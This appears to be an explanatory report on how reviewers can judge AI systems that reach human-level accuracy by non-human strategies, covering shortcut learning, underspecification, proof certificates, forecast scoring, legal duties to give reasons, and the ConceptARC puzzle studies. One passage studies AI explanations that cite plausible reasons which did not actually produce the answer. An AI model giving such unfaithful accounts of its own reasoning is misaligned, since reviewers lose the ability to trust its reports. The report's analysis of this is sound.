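# Reviewing AI systems that match human accuracy by non-human strategies

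## How an AI can match human accuracy by a different route

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers collect past cases with the right answers attached, such as chest X-rays with the eventual diagnosis, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal settings until its answers match. The developers then measure how often the system is right on cases they had held back. In medical imaging and a growing number of other fields, systems can now be as accurate as trained people, or more so. But the procedure rewards only right answers, so a system can equal a radiologist's score without doing anything that a radiologist would recognise as reading an X-ray.

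A *strategy* is the set of cues and steps that a person or system uses to get from a case to an answer. It is *non-human* if a competent practitioner in the field would not use or recognise it. Such strategies are difficult for reviewers because they mostly rely on a *human-style check*, in which they judge whether the answer and its reasons would look right to a practitioner. These checks developed around the mistakes that people make. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) give the example of hospital staff writing on a patient's limb before surgery and counting the instruments afterwards. They argue that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, vary with tiredness, and often come with an admission of not knowing. A reviewer of human work therefore has some idea where to look for mistakes.

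*Trustworthy AI*, a philosophical paper on AI ethics, argues that a higher score alone does not justify siding with an AI over a human expert, because a count of errors leaves out what the errors are like. In its thought experiment, an oncologist judges 950 cases in 1,000 correctly and a medical AI 990, and the two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. To illustrate why the counts do not settle whom to trust, the paper uses an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger sorts photographs of cubes almost perfectly but now and then calls a cube a hippopotamus.

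Making 40 fewer errors per thousand patients is an improvement as long as the odd errors do no more harm than ordinary ones and the next thousand patients resemble the last. Neither condition is safe to assume. A system may have a *failure mode*, a kind of case on which it fails repeatedly, that is rare in the test but common elsewhere. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system is tested on and those it meets in use.

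### Two hospitals

Suppose hospital A tests two systems on 1,000 patients, half of whom have a lung disease. Staff take a portable scanner to the bedside of anyone too weak to move, so 475 of the 500 ill patients (95%) have a portable scan, compared with 25 of the 500 healthy ones (5%). One system has learned to classify anyone with a portable scan as ill, so it flags 475 ill patients and 25 healthy ones, and clears everybody else.

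The first system's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it catches, is 475 out of 500, or 95%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, is also 95%, and so is its overall accuracy. The other system examines the lung tissue and has the same sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy. Real systems usually produce a score instead of a yes or no. The *operating point* is the score above which a system reports a positive finding, and moving it trades sensitivity against specificity.

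A radiologist who looks through the flagged scans will not easily tell the two systems apart either. The lung really is diseased in 475 of the 500 flagged cases, and the radiologist agrees with the answer. If their errors are unrelated, the two systems give the same answer for about 905 of the 1,000 patients.

Hospital B uses one type of scanner for everyone, and half its patients are also ill. If the scanner is portable, the first system flags every patient, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. If the scanner is fixed, the system clears every patient, so its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%. Either way its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, while the tissue-reading system stays at 95% provided the new scanner shows tissue equally well. Accuracy alone could hide this failure. With a fixed scanner and only 100 ill patients in 1,000, the first system would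 be 90% accurate but miss all 100 ill patients.

The scanner type is a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the right answer in the test data but not in general. The numbers in the example are invented, but the cue is real. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* lists portable scans of patients lying down among the cues that misled COVID-19 detectors. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such detectors failed at new hospitals.

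### Why training for accuracy leaves the strategy open

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues did much to popularize the term "shortcut learning" with their 2020 review, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many apparently separate failures of neural networks had this one cause. To illustrate it, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. The network could therefore solve the task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. New pictures made in the same way could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

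People would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was what mattered, so nothing had gone wrong in training. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the surprise at such results to a tacit assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. Researchers have made the same assumption about animals. Their review repeats a story, recalled by a colleague, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, which rats can barely see, but were actually smelling the paint.

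D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) formalize this point in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training searches a family of possible rules for one with a low average error on cases like the training cases, and the standard test estimates that same error on fresh cases of the same kind. Usually many rules come close to the minimum error, and the training process is *underspecified* if it could return any of them. This does no harm while cases stay the same, but it matters when the rules behave differently on other cases, because neither the training nor the test distinguishes between them.

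The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with *D* = 5 and β = 0.4 with *D* = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. The predictions then diverge, and the researchers show two such fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart.

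The same happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies performed about equally on the standard test of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied significantly more, though they did not collapse and the sample was small. The effect was larger in a test on everyday photographs. Fifty copies of one image classifier averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images.

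D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar problem, which they call structural, where a shortcut raises the test score and the best-scoring rule therefore has to include it. In hospital A as described, the scanner rule and the tissue rule score equally well, so chance could determine which one training produces. But if some lungs are hard to read, a system that uses the scanner type in doubtful cases will score higher than one that looks only at tissue, and every retrained copy will tend to learn this shortcut. Comparing several copies can therefore help a reviewer find a strategy that chance selected, but agreement among them doesn't rule out a shortcut they all share.

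Statisticians knew well before deep learning that different models can be equally accurate. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that very different models perform similarly on a wide variety of datasets. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) deals with predictions of reoffending, a noisy task on which many models are equally accurate, so a defendant's score may depend on an arbitrary choice among them. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) concerns forecasting models that are equally accurate but predict different futures.

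Even near-perfect prediction need not mean that a model works the way a human expert would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems yielded a different one. This is more direct evidence of how the model extrapolates to a new task than of what it computes when it predicts an orbit. Kepler also predicted orbits very well without a law of gravity, as Vafa and colleagues point out. The result might not matter to a reviewer who only needs positions,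 but it should concern one who wants to use the model for anything else.

### Three things that "non-human" runs together

In the examples so far, the non-human strategy has been a bad one. "Non-human" also covers two other situations, and treating all three alike leads reviewers to accept some bad strategies and reject some good ones.

When a system relies on a shortcut such as the scanner type, the right response is to stop it from using that cue or to avoid using the system where the cue fails. This is true whether or not radiologists know about the cue. A radiologist could easily learn that portable scans are associated with illness at hospital A, but would still be wrong to diagnose by that association.

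A *valid unfamiliar cue* is one that people did not use but that is truly connected with the outcome. Removing it because it looks odd would throw away knowledge. Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect such cues. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier label a panda a "gibbon". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced this weakness to patterns in the images that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human viewer. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares such patterns to the plumage of certain birds, which looks dull to people but has real colours that look vivid to birds with an extra type of colour receptor.

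But Buckner also warns against treating everything predictive as real. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light was, but the lens produced it. He suggests two tests to tell such artefacts from genuine features. One is to analyse the same data by several methods and check whether the feature recurs. The other is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. The two-hospital case shows a limit of the first test. Any method applied to hospital A's data will find the scanner cue, because the cue is in the data itself. Data from elsewhere would expose it, and so would an intervention, because moving a healthy patient to the portable scanner does not make the patient ill.

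In the third situation, the AI uses familiar facts but computes with them in an unfamiliar way. A chess engine works from the same visible position as a grandmaster but compares far more continuations. The difference is milder in mathematics. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares correct human and model solutions to the same problems. The human solutions often start from a special configuration or a strong theorem, while the model solutions tend to use coordinates or lengthy algebra.

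Here a reviewer can often check the output without examining the strategy, by playing out the engine's line or verifying the proof step by step. This works only where the output can be checked with reasonable effort, and a prognosis is much harder to check than a proof. A system can also fall into more than one of these situations. Modern chess engines, for example, combine search with a learned judgement of positions, which may rest on cues that human players don't use.

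### New failures, or fewer of the old ones

A system that works differently from people could make mistakes they would not, but it could also succeed where they fail. In medicine, that may be why a hospital buys one. Geirhos and colleagues warn about shortcuts, but they also say that matching the human rule is not always the aim.

*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares people and AI models on 1,200 short videos of simulated objects, where the task is to predict whether two of the objects will touch. People were right 74.2% of the time and the best model 73.2%. Yet the model's majority answer over eight training runs differed from the human majority on 26.4% of the videos. When the researchers randomly split the human raters into two halves, the halves' majorities differed on only 4.8%. The 4.8% figure somewhat overstates human consistency,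 because each half pools about 50 people and two individuals would disagree far more often. The differences by type of scene are harder to dismiss. The model was 11.8 points more accurate than people on scenes of linked objects but 10.5 points less accurate on falling dominoes.

On the videos that most people got wrong, people scored 30.7% and the model 50.4%. The questions were yes-or-no, so the model did about as well as guessing, and guessing will outscore people on videos chosen because most people got them wrong. Li and colleagues read the gap as a difference in what people and the model find hard, not as better physical reasoning by the model. Claims that an AI "catches what experts miss" should also be compared with what guessing would score on the same cases.

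Newer models show the division too. Schneier and Sanders wrote in early 2025 that language models' mistakes seemed random, but *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested 18 models, found regular weak spots. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest areas. Yet the models almost always solved the logical deductions on which people did worst. The test's writers set out to make models fail, so the order of topics is more informative than the scores. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), models withstood some image distortions better than people and others worse.

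An AI that matches human accuracy can also have a human-like pattern of errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from filled-in silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers. Thirty of those shared fewer errors with people than people share with one another, but four of the strongest commercial models also reached the human level of shared errors. The comparison is based on only 80 silhouettes and ten observers, and a model can make the same mistakes as people for different reasons.

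## Deciding whether to check the answer, the record or the reasons

A reviewer does not always need to understand an unfamiliar strategy. The reviewer can check some answers directly, no matter what produced them. For others, such as forecasts, the reviewer can only look at how often the system has been right before. Some decisions require reasons even when the system's record is excellent, because the next case may differ from earlier ones or because the law entitles someone to an explanation.

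### Answers that a reviewer can check directly

The clearest example is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker, a program that verifies that each step follows from axioms or results already proved. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and that the proof checker Lean accepted it.

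In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he believed the proof of his own conjecture although he did not yet understand it. He said he believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had already read and understood the proof.

Judging the following two proofs by how closely they resembled human work would have favoured the wrong one. In 2019 two mathematicians claimed to have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, had not yet studied their 19 pages closely, but thought they looked "very approachable and clear" and noted that they used the concepts he expected. The argument turned out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even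 approximately. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness".

What a certificate leaves open is whether the formal statement is the one that people meant. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about functions that turn a string of *n* bits into a number between 0 and 1, and that can be written as a polynomial of degree *d*. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the output when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

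f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping bit 4 always changes the output by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 1 changes the output by 0.2 when bit 2 is on and by nothing when it is off, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the output.

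Suppose whoever entered the statement into Lean had typed *n* instead of *d*. The altered statement is also true, and far easier to prove, because the influences of the *n* bits always add up to at least 4*v*, so at least one must be 4*v*/*n* or more. Lean would certify this too, but the result would not bear on the question about quantum computers. To rule out such a slip, a reviewer has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof uses no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is much less work than following the proof.

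The certificate also doesn't cover how people interpret the theorem. The theorem concerns only yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and it doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's method for factoring large numbers. Yet Aaronson complains that one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the proof had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy".

A reviewer can run a similar but weaker check on legal citations by looking up each case to see whether it exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Checking whether a real case supports the point takes longer, because the reviewer has to read it and find out whether a later court overruled it.

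Even then, the reviewer has checked only what is in the brief. Every citation may be sound while the decisive case on the other side is missing. Radiology has the same problem. A radiologist can look at a spot the system marks on a scan, but when the system clears a scan, there is no particular spot to look at. The only direct check is to read the whole scan again, which is the work the system was meant to save.

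### Judging by the record

A forecast is harder to check than either. Even after the event, a single result proves little, since something with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. Reviewers therefore score forecasters over many questions. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

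Suppose three forecasters each answer the same five questions, and four of the five events happen.

| Forecast for every event | Squared gap, four events that happen | Squared gap, one that does not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 each | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 each | 1 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 80% and the one who said 100% were both on the right side four times out of five, so counting right answers cannot separate them. The Brier score gives the certain one a worse (higher) score. It also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

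By 2026 the best AI forecasters had records close to those of the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots. It uses head-to-head points instead of Brier scores, and a score of zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), but this does not show that the teams were equally good.

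Those figures describe a team of the ten best bots. When Metaculus pooled all 274 bots, the bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and in the individual ranking four professionals finished above every bot. Someone who relies on a particular bot needs to check that bot's own record.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. AI agents finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting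 records.

*The copier line*, a critique of that last test, shows how a good record can mislead. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters are shown the current market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore outscore most of them. Its record would be genuine, but it could not forecast a question that no market had priced. Copying the price is a shortcut, like the scanner rule at hospital A.

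A record therefore supports an answer only if the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the system's output. The record also has to be long enough to separate skill from luck, and in medicine it should ideally come from use on real patients, as in the Swedish randomized trial of AI-supported mammography.

### Whether a good record is enough

The philosopher Alex John London makes the best-known case for relying on a system's record in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London argues that medicine already relies on records. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories of disease, on the other hand, have supported treatments that later proved useless or harmful. When causes are this poorly understood, a hospital that chooses a less accurate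 system because its reasons are easier to follow will misdiagnose more patients, and the reasons may still be wrong. London would limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a broader version in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their evidence of reliability includes past successes and failures, but also formal testing of the software, expert knowledge, and checks on whether results hold up when conditions change. They doubt that explanation tools can replace this evidence, because those tools are also algorithms that somebody has to trust. They add that a trustworthy result does not determine what a doctor ought to do.

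A long record and a known mechanism can both fail to reveal a danger, as happened with aspirin. Doctors had given it to children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness affecting the brain and liver. Researchers had worked out aspirin's main mechanism in 1971, but that gave no obvious warning either. Finding the danger took a better record of the relevant cases, one that compared sick children who had taken aspirin with similar children who hadn't.

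In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for building models whose reasons people can understand from the start. One example predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It classes everyone else as low-risk. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that can draw on more than a hundred items of information. Because COMPAS has so many inputs and a secret formula, a typing error can change a person's score without anyone noticing.

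Rudin also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts. If many different models are about equally accurate, as the Rashomon effect suggests, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple.

The argument is strongest for cases that differ from the record. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned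 the same pattern, so they chose a less accurate model that they could inspect.

No test on held-back patients would have exposed this, because those patients had received the same intensive care. The prediction would have stopped being right if a hospital had acted on it and sent people with asthma home, because that would have removed the treatment that had kept them alive. London's limit on use covers this case, since predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. But the researchers noticed the mismatch by reading a rule, and a hospital that had only the accuracy score could easily have missed it.

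Every argument from a record has the same problem, because what counts as a similar case depends on the system's strategy. Hospital B's patients might look just like hospital A's to a clinician, with the same ages and diseases. Only someone who knew or suspected that the system used the scanner type would see that the record did not apply to hospital B. The changed-conditions tests that Durán and Jongsma recommend could reveal this, but only if somebody thought to vary the scanner.

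Readable models also have limits. Anyone can see that Rudin's rule counts prior offences. But the same count means something different in a city where police record minor offences more readily, and the rule doesn't show that. Images are harder still, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples, but the network still determines what counts as similar.

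Most medical AI is not readable in this way, and hospitals often turn to tools that try to explain the finished system from outside. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that these tools cannot justify individual decisions. A heat map colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected the answer, but it doesn't show what the system found there, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Rudin also distrusts such tools, but would replace the system with a readable one, while Ghassemi and colleagues would test it thoroughly on varied groups of patients. Rudin's remedy is often available when the system works from a table of patient facts, but for scans reviewers mostly have to rely on testing, and the tests need to include places like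 hospital B.

### Where the law requires reasons

US law gives developers of clinical software an incentive to make its reasons reviewable. Software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026. One condition is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that developers describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, so the basis includes the software's record as well as its reasons. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient.

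The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own evidence contradicts it. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

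Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, however well it explains itself. It therefore remains a device under FDA oversight, which can include review before it goes on sale. Using unfamiliar cues can also bring software under this oversight. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test, but it would if the program also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. Software that uses a valid, unfamiliar cue can still reach patients, but by a route that depends more on evidence and less on the clinician's own review.

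European data protection law gives rights to the person affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The scoring company told her little except that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". Its information even suggested that her credit was very good.

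The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

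This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court had already interpreted that phrase broadly in 2023, holding that a credit score itself counts as a decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, guard against automation bias and override them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even when a human made the decision with the AI's help.

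The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the current text of *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. The date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules for classifying those systems are also postponed to December 2027, so the right it grants may be of little use before then.

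Accuracy alone cannot satisfy duties like these. Suppose a lender's model is right about 99% of 10,000 applicants. Quoting that figure to the 100 it judged wrongly would not help them find the mistake. CK needed to know which facts the company had used and how they had counted against her. Accuracy also does not make the grounds for a decision lawful, since a model might predict better by using a person's ethnic origin where the law forbids it.

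Courts and public agencies have a further reason to explain themselves. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on, so a decision made for bad reasons cannot be upheld just because its outcome is defensible. Often there is also no independent outcome to check a decision against. For example, nobody can later observe whether a criminal sentence was fair, and a model that agrees with past judges 95% of the time may have learned their mistakes along with their good judgement.

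### Matching the check to the output

| Type of output | Main check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker and read the statement and definitions | Whether people apply the theorem correctly |
| Legal citation | Look up the case and read it | Relevant cases left out |
| Visible finding on a scan | Look at the marked area | Findings the system missed |
| Forecast or prognosis | Score the record over many cases | Cases unlike those in the record |
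| Diagnosis from cues people cannot see | Test on varied patients and sites | Differences nobody thought to test |
| Decision about a person's rights | Require reasons the person can contest, as well as a good record | Whether the stated reasons produced the decision |

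## Reading the reasons the AI gives

To find out why a system gave an answer, people usually read its stated reasons and ask whether an expert would accept them. This is the most common human-style check, and it combines two questions: whether the reasons are good, meaning that they are true and support the answer, and whether they are *faithful*, meaning that they describe what actually produced the answer.

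Suppose hospital A adds a language model that writes a short report on every patient its two systems flag. The report for the system that reads tissue mentions a hazy patch in the left lung, which did lead to that system's answer. The report for the system that relies on scanner type mentions the same patch, because the patch is there and radiologists' reports on ill patients usually describe one. Both reports give a good reason, but only the first is faithful, and a radiologist could not tell which one by reading them. If the second report had cited the portable scanner, its reason would have been bad but faithful, and far more useful to the hospital.

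### Right answers from unintended rules

The most detailed evidence on whether an AI's reasons are good comes from puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used a set called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares, each next to a changed version of itself. The solver must work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC covers 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per idea and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test cases. The designers meant these to be easy for people.

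The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the main comparison, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, and could write and run Python code. They had to return the finished grid and state the rule in words. The human data came from an earlier study, whose participants had seen the grids as pictures.

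The team then sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule captures the idea the designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule does not fit them. One person classified each rule and a second reviewed it. When four raters independently classified a sample of 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on the numerical order of the digits, which should not matter because the digits are only labels for colours. In a row coded 3, 5, 8, the middle colour is 5 and Claude's rule also gives 5. If the first two colours swap places, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule still gives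 5.

A puzzle about extracting objects produced a stranger rule. The examples show a repeating pattern, and the answer is a single copy of it. This time o3 was working from pictures, and its rule had five steps:

1. Treat the commonest colour as background.
2. Delete the background squares from each row and close the gaps.
3. Cut each row to the shortest stretch that recreates it when repeated, then bring all rows to the width of the longest such stretch, repeating the shorter ones as needed.
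4. Remove empty rows.
5. Keep the shortest block of rows that recreates the whole list when repeated.

The rule works on this invented grid, where 0 is the background:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 2 0 1 2 0
0 3 4 0 3 4 0
0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The two middle rows become 1 2 1 2 and 3 4 3 4, then shorten to 1 2 and 3 4, which together are one copy of the pattern. If the pattern is instead a plain two-by-two block of colour 5, each middle row becomes 5 5 5 5, and the shortest stretch that recreates it is a single 5. The two rows are identical, so the last step keeps only one, and the answer is one square instead of four. A person copying one of the objects would not make that mistake.

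The table gives the results for grids presented as digits. The last four columns divide up the right answers only.

| | Answers right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

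o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. The true human figure could be higher, because nearly 19% of people's right answers came with no rule or one too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been bad, the human figure would be 26%, just below o3's and well above Claude's 19%. That is an extreme assumption, but it means that the gap between people and Claude is less certain than the gap between people and o3.

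Beger and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. People saw colours while the models received digits, and people working from digits might have taken some of the same shortcuts.

### Whether the odd rules did any harm

The study also classified the rules that came with wrong answers, so accuracy can be calculated for each kind of rule. o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The corresponding figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. o3's overall accuracy of 76% therefore concealed a large group of cases in which it was nearly always right and a smaller group in which it was wrong almost half the time. Someone reading the rules could have told many of these cases apart without knowing the correct answers.

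Part of this difference may arise because hard puzzles lead to both odd rules and wrong answers. The puzzles also favour the intended rule because the designers used it to define the right answer, so another rule can at best match it. Nobody designed the link between a lung scan and a disease, so an odd rule for reading scans could rest on a valid cue.

Reading a rule can also expose a weakness that more testing of the same kind would miss. In one puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells it fills divided by the area of the smallest box around them. The rule usually works because other shapes partly cover the bottom one. It fits the examples and would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. But it would fail if a thin ring lay on top of a solid square, because the ring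 would have the lower density.

More test grids help if they vary enough. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to several recent open-weight models. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of those failures may be slips rather than bad rules. A model that knew the right rule but slipped on one grid in 20 would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

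The three models that Beger and colleagues studied date from 2025. Newer models score much higher on puzzles of this kind, but higher scores don't show whether their rules have become more like people's. The researchers ran a small test on a later model, GPT-5.2, in which they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which doesn't change the puzzle itself. On the original ARC puzzles, from which ConceptARC derives, the model's accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. The researchers conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the digits and may have been using numerical shortcuts. The unusual format may also have been harder for it to read.

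### Right rules with wrong answers

When the researchers showed the same three models pictures of the grids, accuracy fell sharply. With Python available, o3 got 29.2% right, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. Yet o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases, Claude in 14.4% and Gemini in 23.5%. The models often found the intended rule but misread the picture, for example by getting the grid's size wrong or putting an object slightly out of place. Such errors appeared in about half of the o3 cases the researchers could assess and in 77% of Gemini's.

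The models' accuracy understated their abstract reasoning, but their stated reasons would have misled anyone who needed a correct grid. Gemini gave the intended rule four times as often as it gave the right answer. Similarly, a medical model could correctly describe what a collapsed lung looks like and then report one on the wrong side. A reviewer has to check both that the explanation is medically sound and that it fits the particular scan.

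### Flawed explanations of correct diagnoses

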